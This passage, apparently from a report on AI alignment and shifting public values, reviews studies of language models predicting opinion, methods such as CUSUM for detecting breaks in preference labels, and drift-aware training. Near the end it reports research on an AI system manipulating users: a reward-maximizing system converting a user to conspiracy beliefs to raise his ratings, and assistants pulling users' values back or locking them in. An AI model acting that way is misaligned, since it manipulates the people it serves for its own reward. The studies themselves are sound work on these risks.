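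The model depends heavily on this information. One measure of its accuracy is how often it ranks a randomly chosen "agree" answer above a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing would do this half the time. When Kim and Lee shuffled the numbers that represent years, this rate barely fell, from 85.7 to 84.9 percent. When they shuffled the numbers that represent respondents, it fell to 72 percent. The model therefore learns what a year was like mainly from the people surveyed in it, and no such survey data exists for future years.

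The method is better suited to reconstructing the past. The model used answers about same-sex marriage that began in 2006 to estimate support back to the 1970s, and its estimates closely matched other organizations' polls from 1992 onward. It also estimated opinion on busing children to desegregate schools, a question dropped from the survey in the 1990s, and its figure for 2019 was close to the result of a Gallup poll that year.

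On questions where opinion varied most from year to year, a simple trend line did about as well as the model, with an average error of 4.4 points compared with the model's 4.5. The model did better when data were available for only two other years, with an error of 4.7 points compared with 5.5 for the best trend line. The model did much worse on questions the survey had never asked, coming within five points of the true share only 17.5 percent of the time.

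Kim and Lee suggest that predicting answers to unasked questions might let researchers study sensitive opinions without asking about them directly. But the model learned from survey answers, so when respondents conceal a view, it will tend to predict the answer they give instead, as a reward model does for the same reason.

### Predicting new surveys

Training on survey results also helps language models with questions they have not seen. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, assembled a dataset called SubPOP and trained models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. The models learned to predict what share of a given group, such as Southerners or college graduates, would choose each answer.

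On survey waves left out of training, this reduced the distance between predicted and actual answers by 32 to 46 percent compared with the best alternative methods. When most people answered "very likely", the distance measure treats a prediction of "very unlikely" as a larger error than "somewhat likely". The improvement was similar on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs.

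Those waves covered topics that were new to the models, but they were not necessarily later than the training data. The training data started with wave 61, while the test included wave 26, which was about firearms. A model can do well on such a test by learning how opinions on different subjects correlate, without learning how those opinions change. Suh and colleagues list changing opinions over time among the questions they did not explore.

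*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared five high-quality polls with the answers of several language models that were queried almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign. All nine model setups that gave usable answers overstated how favorably Americans viewed Kamala Harris. The median prediction was about 60 percent favorable, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two models put the figure well above 80 percent. Giving models internet access did not consistently improve accuracy. Errors on Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions.

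The comparison was not exact, because the prompts asked for exit poll results while the benchmarks were pre-election polls. But that difference can hardly explain predictions above 80 percent. The models are also two years old, and the researchers asked them simple questions without trying to improve their forecasts.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that current models are considerably better. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, they tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 250 questions from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after developers had finished training the models. To match a model's accuracy, a pollster would have to interview between 7 and 49 randomly chosen people, depending on the model. A poll of 49 people has a typical error of about 7 percentage points when opinion is split 60 to 40.

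For 44 questions that one poll repeated within five weeks, Bang and colleagues could also compare the models with the previous result:

| Source of the prediction | Worth in respondents | Typical error on a 60–40 question |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model | 18 | 11.5 points |
| Best model | 86 | 5.3 points |
| Previous result for the same question | 286 | 2.9 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2, given the previous result | 390 | 2.5 points |

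Half of the repeated questions were asked again within 12 days, so opinion had little time to move and the previous result predicted the next one well. Claude Fable 5.2's forecasts were more accurate than the previous result, but differed from it by less than one point on average. Such small adjustments are sensible when opinion is stable, but a forecast of almost no change would have missed the 25-point drop in the share of Americans who wanted less immigration. A few weeks of polling cannot show whether the model would adjust more when needed.

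Asking more models hardly helps, because they make similar mistakes. On the 250 new questions, all 16 together were as informative as 50 respondents, one more than the best model alone. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93 percent of the time. So if developers replace human judges with several AI models, agreement among the models is weak evidence that they have judged public opinion correctly.

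Real answers to other questions in the same survey helped much more. Giving Claude Fable 5.2 half of a survey's results made its predictions for the other half worth about 50 respondents, up from about 31. Recent results from other pollsters made almost no difference. As in Kim and Lee's study, the useful information came largely from the people whose opinions the model had to predict.

### Simulated people are too alike

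Cascades depend on how much people differ, so a model could predict average opinion perfectly and still be useless for studying them. Researchers have therefore tried simulating individuals by giving a language model one person's characteristics at a time and asking how that person would answer.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used choices between policy proposals made by 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil. They gave models from three open-weight families the participants' profiles and had them choose between the same proposals. They then mapped the real and simulated people, placing those who made similar choices close together. In the main comparisons, the variance among simulated people was 0.4 to 10.5 percent of the variance among real people.

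In the earlier example, thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 35 percent and a standard deviation of 20 points. Open dissent starts with the roughly 4 percent of people who dissent whatever others do, and it spreads to nearly everyone. If simulation reduced the variance of thresholds to 10.5 percent of its true value, the standard deviation would fall to about 6.5 points. Practically nobody would dissent first, so the simulated society would stay silent. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia measured policy preferences rather than thresholds, but a simulation that makes people too alike is likely to leave out the unusual individuals who start cascades.

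The simulated choices were also unreliable. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed 12 to 31 percent of them. On a shared set of decisions in Chile, the models matched people's actual choices 53 to 61 percent of the time, while always predicting the more popular proposal was right 68 percent of the time. Explaining in the prompt which end of the political scale was left and which was right made the left-right divisions more realistic but did not restore the missing variety.

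Asking a model for the whole distribution of answers at once avoids much of this problem. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared this approach with simulating individuals on 84 policy questions for 20 demographic groups. The study used GPT-4o mini, an older model, and survey data from 2022. The directly predicted distribution was closer to the real one in 77 percent of cases. Answers from simulated individuals varied far too little, while the direct predictions varied slightly too much.

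### What models may know about concealed views

Language models are trained on anonymous and private writing as well as public statements, so their outputs might reflect hidden preferences that ordinary survey answers do not show.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) comes close to testing whether models can anticipate sudden shifts in public values. In a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, 69 percent were willing to give 1 percent of their income to help address climate change, but people thought that only 43 percent of others were. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four language models to estimate this perceived willingness for each country.

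Given only a country's name, the best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by an average of 7.6 points, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 13. Adding the true share of people who were willing reduced the error to about 5.4 points for both Claude and Llama 4 Maverick, but increased it for the other two models, which relied too heavily on the new figure. All the models did worse in poorer countries and in countries with less internet access.

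The survey dates from 2021 and 2022, so the models could have seen its results during training. To check for memorization, Powdthavee and Geiger gave some countries the wrong names, but this changed the errors little. Reversing the figures for willingness significantly increased the errors of three of the models, but not those of Claude, the most accurate model. Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models reasoned from the data, though this is less certain for Claude because the false figures affected it less.

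The study shows that language models can represent pluralistic ignorance when a survey supplies people's own views, but not that they could have inferred those views, because the models estimated only what people believed about others. A developer who had measured private support could still use such estimates to find issues on which people misjudge one another. Publishing the true figures might change behavior, as it did among the Saudi men. Some respondents may also have overstated their willingness to give money, in which case misjudgment of others explains only part of the gap between 69 and 43 percent.

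Asking a model directly what people privately think has another drawback, since its training may affect what it will answer. Chupilkin ran list experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The ordinary items were four factual statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals," and one of the sensitive items was that torture can sometimes be justified. Chupilkin ran each version of the list 100 times.

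Adding the false but harmless statement that the sun rises in the west did not change the average count, but adding the statement that mass surveillance can sometimes be justified raised it for all three models. Claude and Gemini also showed some agreement that torture, discrimination and a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. But when Chupilkin asked yes-or-no questions, Claude rejected every sensitive statement, and the other two models accepted only the surveillance statement.

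These results concern the models' own answers and don't measure how many people hide such views. They do suggest that the same model can answer direct and indirect questions differently. Researchers could look for traces of human concealment by having a model predict both the direct answers and the list estimate for a new survey before the results are published. A model that had learned only the general rule that people hide intolerant views would not have predicted the concealment of gay identity in the 2012 study of sexuality.

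### Testing models on text from before a shift

Today's language models were trained on accounts of the fall of the Berlin Wall, so they cannot be used to test whether it was foreseeable. A fair test needs a model trained only on text from before the shift. Several research groups have recently built models that could allow such tests. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on text up to 1913. Another model, Talkie, was trained on text up to 1930.

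*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Talkie and other models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. One question is how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The right answer comes from an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, and a wrong one comes from a colonial commission. On questions of this kind, Talkie gave the highest probability to a suitable passage 25 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for a model of the same design trained on modern web text. When models wrote their own answers, commercial models did better than those trained only on old text, but none was fully convincing.

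The tasks in *Chronologic* require models to represent the views of their period, not to foresee how those views would change. Luo and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,344 historical events, but it is meant to check what a model knows and whether any later knowledge has leaked in. A test of foresight could ask a 1913 model about women's right to vote, which Britain and the United States both extended within the next seven years. It would also have to include issues on which opinion did not change, because otherwise a model that always predicted reform would get a perfect score.

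Even an ideal historical model would have the same gaps as the written record. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns against treating such a model as a person sampled from the past, because the sources are biased in what they preserve of everyday speech and marginalized groups. The gaps are probably worst where people had most to fear from writing down what they thought.

More recent shifts would be easier to test because far more text is available and many older language models still exist. For example, GPT-4o mini's training data end in October 2023, so researchers could ask it to forecast the next two years of American opinion on immigration. If it predicted both the rise in opposition in 2024 and the much larger fall in 2025, that would be evidence that it can anticipate such shifts, though a single success could be luck.

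For East Germany, when a text became available matters as much as when someone wrote it. A diary from the spring of 1989 might record discontent that its writer hid from others, but if its owner published it only after the Wall fell, no forecaster could have used it that summer. Including such documents would test whether private writing contained signs of the coming change, but a test of whether a model could have predicted it at the time would have to leave them out.

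## Detecting a break in preference data

A developer who could not forecast a shift may still notice it soon after it starts. This requires finding a structural break, a point at which the process that generates the data changes. Economists developed tests that search past records for breaks. Other methods, some from industrial quality control, check each new observation as it arrives.

### Breaks in past records

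The economist Gregory Chow proposed a test in 1960 for a break at a known date. The analyst supplies the data, a statistical model and the date. The test fits the model once to the whole record, then separately to the periods before and after the date, and compares the errors. If S is a sum of squared errors, n the number of observations and k the number of fitted parameters, the test statistic is

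F = [(S_all − S_before − S_after) / k] / [(S_before + S_after) / (n − 2k)]

Suppose people disagree with a reward model 20 percent of the time in one year and 30 percent in the next, and monthly figures typically lie 3 points from the average for their year. The squared errors add up to 816 around a single average for all 24 months, but only 216 around a separate average for each year. The F statistic is then about 61. Without a break, it would exceed 4.3 only 5 percent of the time.

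Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that a high F may reflect a change at some time other than the chosen date. If disagreement rose two months before a court ruling, a test at the date of the ruling would probably still find a break, and the analyst might wrongly credit the ruling.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's 1998 method does not require the analyst to specify a break date. The analyst sets a maximum number of breaks, commonly five, and a minimum segment length, usually 15 percent of the record. The method fits the model to every permitted division of the record and takes the largest F-statistic. If this is significant, it tests for a second break, then a third, and stops when another break no longer improves the fit enough. It estimates the number of breaks, their dates and separate parameters for each segment.

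Searching many dates makes a high F more likely to occur by chance, so the threshold has to be higher than in Chow's test. Boldea and Hall suggest a significance level of 1 percent for each of up to five tests, which keeps the overall risk of a false finding to about 5 percent. They also recommend using simulated data to set the threshold, because the standard tables assume that the data stay equally variable throughout. Preference data often violate this assumption, since a share near 50 percent varies more from sample to sample than a share near 90 percent.

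The method is poorly suited to detecting breaks as they happen because it requires a minimum segment length. In ten years of monthly data, it could not place a break in the last 18 months. It also helps little with yearly polls, which provide few observations. The 25-point fall in the share of Americans who wanted less immigration was obvious without a formal test, but people noticed it late because Gallup's surveys were a year apart.

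### Watching labels as they arrive

For a faster alarm, a developer could use the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe how it works. The developer specifies how probable each kind of label is before and after the change, and a threshold. The method keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

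new total = max(0, old total + ln(probability after the change / probability before it))

Suppose again that disagreement with a reward model rises from 20 to 30 percent. Each label that disagrees with the model adds ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.405, to the total, and each label that agrees adds ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.134. If the total is at zero and the next three labels are a disagreement, an agreement and a disagreement, it goes to 0.41, then 0.27, then 0.68.

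Before the change, the total tends to fall, and the formula keeps it from going below zero. After the change, each label adds an average of

0.3 × 0.405 − 0.7 × 0.134 ≈ 0.028 nats

where a nat is a unit of evidence based on natural logarithms. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the new distribution of labels is from the old one.

The threshold determines how often the method raises false alarms. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that a threshold of ln(β) keeps false alarms at least β observations apart on average, as *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) recounts. For β = 10,000 labels, the threshold is 9.2. At 0.028 nats per label, the total crosses it after roughly 330 labels.

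This estimate is approximate and becomes more accurate as false alarms become rarer. The guarantee is also conservative, since false alarms in this example would be much further apart than 10,000 labels. But no method that uses the same labels can be much faster while meeting a strict limit on false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in language models' answers, explains why: a detector must gather enough evidence to meet the limit, and the divergence determines how much each observation supplies.

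Rarer false alarms cost little extra time. Raising the guaranteed interval from 10,000 to a million labels increases the delay only from about 330 to 490. The size of the change matters far more:

| Disagreement rises from 20 percent to | Evidence per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 percent | 0.0003 nats | 30,000 |
| 25 percent | 0.0074 nats | 1,250 |
| 30 percent | 0.028 nats | 330 |
| 50 percent | 0.22 nats | 41 |

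These figures assume that the developer knows both rates. If the developer expects a rise to 30 percent but the true figure is 22 percent, the total still tends to fall after the change and will cross the threshold only by chance. Running several totals at once, each tuned to a different rate, reduces this problem. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves that some methods can detect any fixed rise in an average even when its size is unknown beforehand, though the guarantees weaken as the rise shrinks toward zero.

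A developer would also have to monitor topics separately. Suppose 1 percent of labels concern a contested topic, and disagreement on that topic alone rises from 20 to 30 percent. Overall disagreement then rises from 20 to 20.1 percent, which takes about three million labels to detect. A running total for that topic would detect the change after only 330 labels on the topic, or some 33,000 labels in all. If people label ten answers on the topic a week, collecting those 330 labels takes almost eight months.

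Adams and MacKay's method takes a different approach and puts out probabilities instead of an alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, consider every possible time since the last break. The user supplies a statistical model of the data between breaks and a hazard, the chance that a break occurs at any given step. With each new observation, the method

- calculates how well each possible starting point for the current segment would have predicted the observation
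- shifts probability toward the starting points that predicted it well
- sets aside some probability, according to the hazard, for a new break

The method gives a probability for each possible time since the last break, along with a forecast of the next observation. When it assigns a high probability to a very recent break, its forecast becomes less certain because it relies on less data. A reward model could usefully become less confident in its scores after a likely break, too.

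Adams and MacKay tested the method on daily returns of the Dow Jones stock index from 1972 to 1975, among other data, assuming that volatility changed about once every 250 trading days. Nobody knows how often public values shift suddenly. Someone who assumes that such shifts are very rare will need more evidence to conclude that one has happened.

| Method | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
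| Chow test | A past record, a model and one date | Whether the model's parameters differ before and after the date |
| Bai and Perron | A past record, a model, a maximum number of breaks and a minimum segment length | The number of breaks and their estimated dates |
| CUSUM | New labels, their probabilities before and after a change, and a threshold | An alarm |
| Bayesian online detection | New labels, a model and an assumed frequency of breaks | Probabilities for the time since the last break |

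### When concealment hides the break

All of these methods depend on a change in the recorded data. If people change their minds but keep giving the same public answers, the labels have the same distribution before and after the change. The divergence is then zero, and no test on those labels can do better than chance, however many there are. A detector might still raise an alarm after the change, but only at its false alarm rate.

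Public answers sometimes do reveal a change in private preferences. In the society where 90 percent of people choose answer A in public, only 27 percent privately prefer it. If private preferences move another 0.5 away from A on the log-odds scale and the pressure stays the same, the share choosing B rises from 10 to about 15 percent. A running total tuned to this change would detect it in about 630 labels. But the labels would look the same if the pressure had eased by 0.5 and nobody had changed their mind, so an alarm would not be enough to tell which had happened. New raters or a new questionnaire could also set it off.

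A developer needs private labels to detect a change in people's private views when what they say publicly stays the same. If raters regularly judge some answers under conditions they trust to be anonymous, 330 of those labels are enough to detect a rise in disagreement from 20 to 30 percent. List experiments would take much longer to detect the same rise.

Even without private data, prompt detection can give some warning if a cascade begins slowly. Anyone tracking street protests in East Germany would have seen a warning in the first large Leipzig march, two weeks before the decisive one, but election results would have shown no change.

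### Early-warning signals

Some systems may show signs of an approaching break before their average behavior changes much. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues drew wide attention to this idea in a 2009 article in *Nature*. According to *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* (2024), systems near a tipping point recover more slowly from disturbances. As a result, measurements vary more, and each one is more similar to the last.

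The threshold model with a bell curve can show why. Suppose an incident briefly adds a few dissenters. If the slope of the curve C(d) at the resting point is 0.4, about 0.4 of the extra dissent remains after one round, 0.16 after two, and so on. As the resting point nears the fold at which it disappears, the slope approaches 1 and the extra dissent takes longer to die out. If random incidents of the same typical size occur in every round,

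variance of dissent = variance of the incidents / (1 − slope²)

When the mean threshold falls from 40 to 36 percent, the slope rises from 0.37 to 0.77. As a result, 45 percent of the extra dissent remains three rounds after an incident, compared with 5 percent at the higher threshold, and the variance roughly doubles.

This signal would be hard to read in a survey. Open dissent also rises in this example, from about 3 to 8 percent, and in surveys of 1,000 people that rise would more than double the variance due to sampling, even if society were no slower to recover. The level of dissent would be easier to track, since a CUSUM could detect the rise in about 340 answers. But neither measure would show how close 8 percent is to the tipping point unless the analyst also knew the thresholds.

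The signals also appear only if a society approaches its tipping point gradually and fluctuates visibly along the way. A large shock can push a society past its tipping point without any earlier slowing. If fear keeps everyone silent, there is no open dissent to fluctuate, and if people cannot take back what they have done, there is no recovery to measure. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) analyzes a version of the model in which people who join never leave, so extra participation never dies out. In one of its examples, about a quarter of a very large population ends up taking part if the initial group is just under one ninth of the population, and everyone does if it is just over.

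Evidence from real systems is mixed. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that this signal gave no useful warning of honey bee colony collapse. It cites, among other research, a study that found a warning signal before a lake changed state, another that found such signals of limited use for lakes, and a third on false alarms about sudden sea ice loss. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024), on crises without tipping points, cites conflicting studies on whether the brain shows slowing before epileptic seizures.

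Tests on human behavior are scarcer. *Anticipating Tipping Points for Disordered Traffic* (2024) looks for slowing before traffic congestion, and other researchers have simulated diseases and opinions that spread together. Traffic sensors can take readings every few seconds, but pollsters may ask a moral question only once a year. None of these studies tests the signals on records of a real change in public values, so they don't yet justify relying on such warnings.

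### Telling change from noise

After detecting a possible break, a developer still has to decide whether people's values have changed. The kidney study shows how hard this can be even when nobody has an obvious reason to hide a view. Keswani and colleagues analyzed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time.

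On average, people changed their answers on 6 to 20 percent of the repeated comparisons, more often when the comparison was difficult. Answers were fairly stable when one feature favored one patient and seven favored the other, but less stable when four features favored each, so the changes were not purely random.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session. They compared the 147 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively stable with the 153 for whom neither was. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual models for both groups.

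The stable participants relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. They may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, in which case a developer might prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell the reason from choices alone and should also ask people to explain their choices.

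An individual's record is also too short for reliable detection. At 60 comparisons a session, a rise in disagreement from 20 to 30 percent would take five or six sessions to detect, and the study had at most five. Pooling participants provides enough data, but the rise could then reflect fatigue, because tired people also disagree with a model more often. A developer could therefore track both how often people disagree with the model and which answers they choose on a fixed set of repeated questions. Fatigue would tend to push the share choosing each answer toward 50 percent, whereas a shift in values could change which answer the majority chooses.

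### Training on preferences that drift

After detecting a change, a developer has to decide what to do with the old data. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO so that older labels count for less. Each label's weight in training is

weight = γ^(age − 1)

where age is the number of time steps since someone gave the label. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

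Suppose a dataset covers 100 steps with equal numbers of labels, and every preference reverses at step 81. Only 20 percent of the labels reflect the new preferences, so ordinary DPO learns the old ones. Under the weighting, those labels have 65 percent of the total weight, so the model learns the new preferences. The new labels gain a majority of the weight after about 14 steps, whereas without weighting they would have to make up more than half the record. The drawback is that the model uses less of its data when preferences have not changed. By a standard measure of precision, the weighted dataset is equivalent to only about 39 steps of equally weighted labels.

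Son and colleagues tested such sudden changes by switching the source of the labels from one reward model to another at a chosen time step. When the change was recent and affected most labels, the weighted method was as much as 20 percent more accurate than ordinary methods. With no change, it did as well as ordinary DPO. They also simulated gradual drift by moving from American survey answers toward those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method was right more than 60 percent of the time, against about 55 percent for the ordinary methods. Adding the time step to each prompt did not help much.

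Weighting by age discards old evidence even on questions where nobody has changed their mind. In *PEARL* (2026), Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy propose forgetting only where predictions fail. Their system chooses one of several language models' answers to show a user and learns from the user's rating. If a rating is further from the prediction than usual for that user, the system becomes less certain about answers with similar features and explores more alternatives. If a user starts to prefer short answers, the system can adapt without having to relearn that they value accuracy.

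Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on ratings from 1,500 people and 21 language models, again with simulated changes. Under moderate drift, their method scored 4 points higher than always choosing the answer with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. Models that did not update scored 0.480, below the 0.537 for random choice. They also prove that if some users' preferences reverse, the total loss from a model that does not update grows in proportion to the number of interactions.

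The paper describes its method as detecting a change within one interaction, but this is a looser standard than CUSUM's. The latest error makes up 70 percent of the running average, so a single odd rating can set off more exploration. The method restores uncertainty in about 40 percent of interactions. That may be acceptable when choosing an answer for one user, since a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct, but it would be a poor basis for announcing that public values have changed.

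Some preference changes are impossible for any learning method to track. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, construct a case with three options and two opposite preference patterns, one ranking the options 1, 2, 3 and the other 3, 2, 1. If the pattern is chosen at random each round, every comparison is equally likely to go either way, and no algorithm can reliably find a good option. They also prove that an algorithm can track important changes efficiently if preferences always follow a consistent ranking and the strengths of preference between options stay within certain limits. The three-option case is extreme, since real opinion does not reverse at random with every label.

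Other methods, such as *LifeAlign* (2025), train a language model on new preferences while preserving its earlier behavior. This is useful if the new labels cover a new subject, but if the public has reversed its view, the earlier behavior may need to change. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, therefore treats the problem as deciding which values to keep, update or apply only in certain contexts. A break test can help locate a possible shift, but it cannot determine which of these responses is right.

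New preference labels may also influence a language model less than developers expect. *Value Drifts* (2025) examined how models' stances on topics such as abortion changed during training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, largely set these stances. Further training on two popular preference datasets barely moved them, whether it used DPO or either of two other algorithms. Updating only the preference labels might therefore hardly change a model's stance, unless the new labels bear more directly on the disputed question. Simulations by Tomašev and colleagues suggest that slow updating may also slow changes in the values of people who use the system.

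The tests of weighting and selective forgetting also rely on the assumption that new labels show what people now prefer. But some people join a cascade only under pressure, so a method that forgets quickly may just learn their falsified preferences sooner. After an alarm, a developer could compare private and observed answers again before retraining the model.

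## How a deployed model behaves during a shift

Collecting and checking new labels takes time, and people keep using the old model in the meantime. The forum essay *static vs dynamic alignment* uses the term "static alignment" for a system that serves what people wanted when it was trained rather than what they want now. An outdated film recommender merely annoys its users, but an outdated assistant that people consult every day may also affect how much their values change.

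### An assistant that pulls people back

Tomašev and colleagues model this influence mathematically. Each simulated person has values V and a personal assistant with an estimate M of those values. At every step, the estimate moves toward the person's values, and the values move toward the estimate:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V)

The learning rate λ determines how quickly the assistant updates. In practice, α measures how strongly the assistant influences its user, although the paper calls it "alignment strength." The full model adds random exploration, the influence of friends and learning from experience.

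Suppose those other forces are absent, and the person's values V jump from 0 to 1 while the model's estimate M is still 0. If λ is 0.1 and α is 0, V stays at 1 and M closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step. The gap after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, so it takes about 22 steps to shrink to a tenth of its original size.

Now let α be 0.1 as well. After one step V has slipped to 0.9 and M has risen to 0.1, and after two they are at 0.82 and 0.18. To find where they meet, consider the quantity λV + αM. A step changes V by α(M − V) and M by λ(V − M), so the quantity changes by

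λα(M − V) + αλ(V − M) = 0

It therefore keeps its initial value, which is λ × 1 + α × 0 = λ. When V and M meet at some value x, it equals (λ + α)x, so

x = λ / (λ + α) = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5

The assistant has undone half of the shift. With λ at 0.4 instead, 80 percent of it would survive.

A developer could easily miss this. The gap between V and M now shrinks to a tenth of its original size in about 10 steps instead of 22, because both are moving. The assistant that pulls people back therefore seems to adapt faster than the one that leaves them alone, if the developer measures only how well each assistant's estimate matches the user.

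### Shocks when people keep learning

In the paper's simulations, the shock changes E, the values that best suit current social conditions. People's values, V, then move gradually toward E through experience, which adds w(E − V) to each step. This pull continues as long as V differs from E, so the assistant delays the shift without cancelling it. Tomašev and colleagues prove that in their basic model, the effects of a temporary shock always die out if all the rates are positive.

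The delay can still be long. With the paper's default rates, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the equations for a single user give these times:

| Pull of the assistant (α) | Steps until the user completes 90 percent of the shift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 286 |

In one simulation, an extreme shock left people with an α of 0.5 poorly adapted for the rest of the run, while people with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly. The first group kept using their assistants because the assistants still matched them, which the paper calls a trust trap. But the run ended 120 steps after the shock, when a single user at the default rates would still have more than a third of the adjustment left to make. The first group may therefore have just needed more time to adapt.

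Steady change produces a similar lag. If E moves by v per step, the user trails it by v(α + λ)/(λw), which is twice as far when α equals λ as when α is zero. The gap between user and assistant is v/λ for any α, so again we can't detect the extra lag by checking how closely the two match.

Institutions can add to the delay if they respond to what people currently value. In an extension of the model, social conditions (E) move partly toward the population's average values, at a rate κ. When κ equals w, social conditions change at half their original speed without any pull from assistants, and at a third of it when assistants also pull with α equal to λ.

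As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which α falls when the user is far from E and recovers afterwards. Lowering α alone would leave M near the old values, and M would pull the user back once α recovered, so they also raise λ during the shock. Even a simple pause helps. If α were zero for the first 22 steps of the reduced case and then returned to 0.1, V and M would meet at 0.95.

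However, the system must know E to follow this rule, and nobody can look up the right values for a changing society. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using proxies. An alarm from a break detector might serve as one, but raising λ in response would also make the assistant quicker to absorb whatever people say under new pressure. In their model, they also assume that moving toward E is good, though they acknowledge that attachment to older values may protect people against harmful shifts, such as the erosion of human rights protections.

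Many developers also train assistants on a written set of principles, which another extension represents as a fixed point C that attracts M. This can permanently keep users from reaching E. If E is 1, C is 0, and M moves toward C as quickly as toward the user, then at the default rates the user settles at 0.5. This outcome is lock-in if E is the better position and a useful safeguard if C is better.

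Nobody has measured α. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views, and another in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 percent for at least two months. These results show that models can change people's opinions, but in neither experiment was the model pulling people toward values they had held earlier.

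### Value lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one way value lock-in, the danger that motivated ProgressGym, could become permanent. In the paper's scenario, a group of people and one assistant all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The assistant learns from the people, who then treat its answer as independent evidence and so count their own opinions twice.

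Let λ₁ be the assistant's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the assistant. With N participants, including the assistant, the group becomes confident of a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

For 100 people and one assistant, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. Each person's own evidence grows by a fixed amount per step, while the double-counted confidence multiplies, so new evidence matters less and less. In the basic model of Tomašev and colleagues, experience always keeps the same weight, so people eventually recover. The two papers disagree about permanence because they make different assumptions about how people treat new evidence.

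Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in in a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages turned downward after each of three model updates. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. People whose views haven't changed may also raise fewer topics with a chatbot once they have learned what it is good for. The researchers describe their evidence as early-stage.

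A system can also have an incentive to change people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function depends on a state of mind that the system can alter. In its example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each later one at +100. Three in a row total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, more than the system would get by leaving him alone. A system that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

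Sticking to Bob's initial preferences removes this incentive but can cause lock-in. If he is already a believer when developers fit the reward model, the best policy is to keep him one and to win him back if he loses interest. Periodic retraining may not help, because Bob will say again that he likes what he sees. Lock-in also weakens break detection, because it prevents the change in labels that a detector would look for.

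Retraining on the wider public's answers has a similar weakness. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that models partly shape human behavior before anyone records it as human data. It adds that this feedback loop may be weaker if people use a variety of models or distrust the models' advice.

### Estimates that start or stop a cascade

A model can also influence a shift just by showing people what others think. In the society where 90 percent choose answer A in public but only 27 percent would do so without pressure, the pressure toward A is 4 × (2p − 1), where p is the share visibly choosing A. Suppose a developer publishes the correct private figure of 27 percent, and people now judge p by averaging that figure with the share they see. The visible share drops to 42 percent in the first round and 10 percent in the second, then settles at about 2 percent. Even if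 people gave the published figure only 5 percent of the weight, the majority for A would collapse within about a dozen rounds.

The published figure of 27 percent was an accurate measurement, but it was badly wrong as a forecast. Most people who sincerely prefer A end up hiding that preference.

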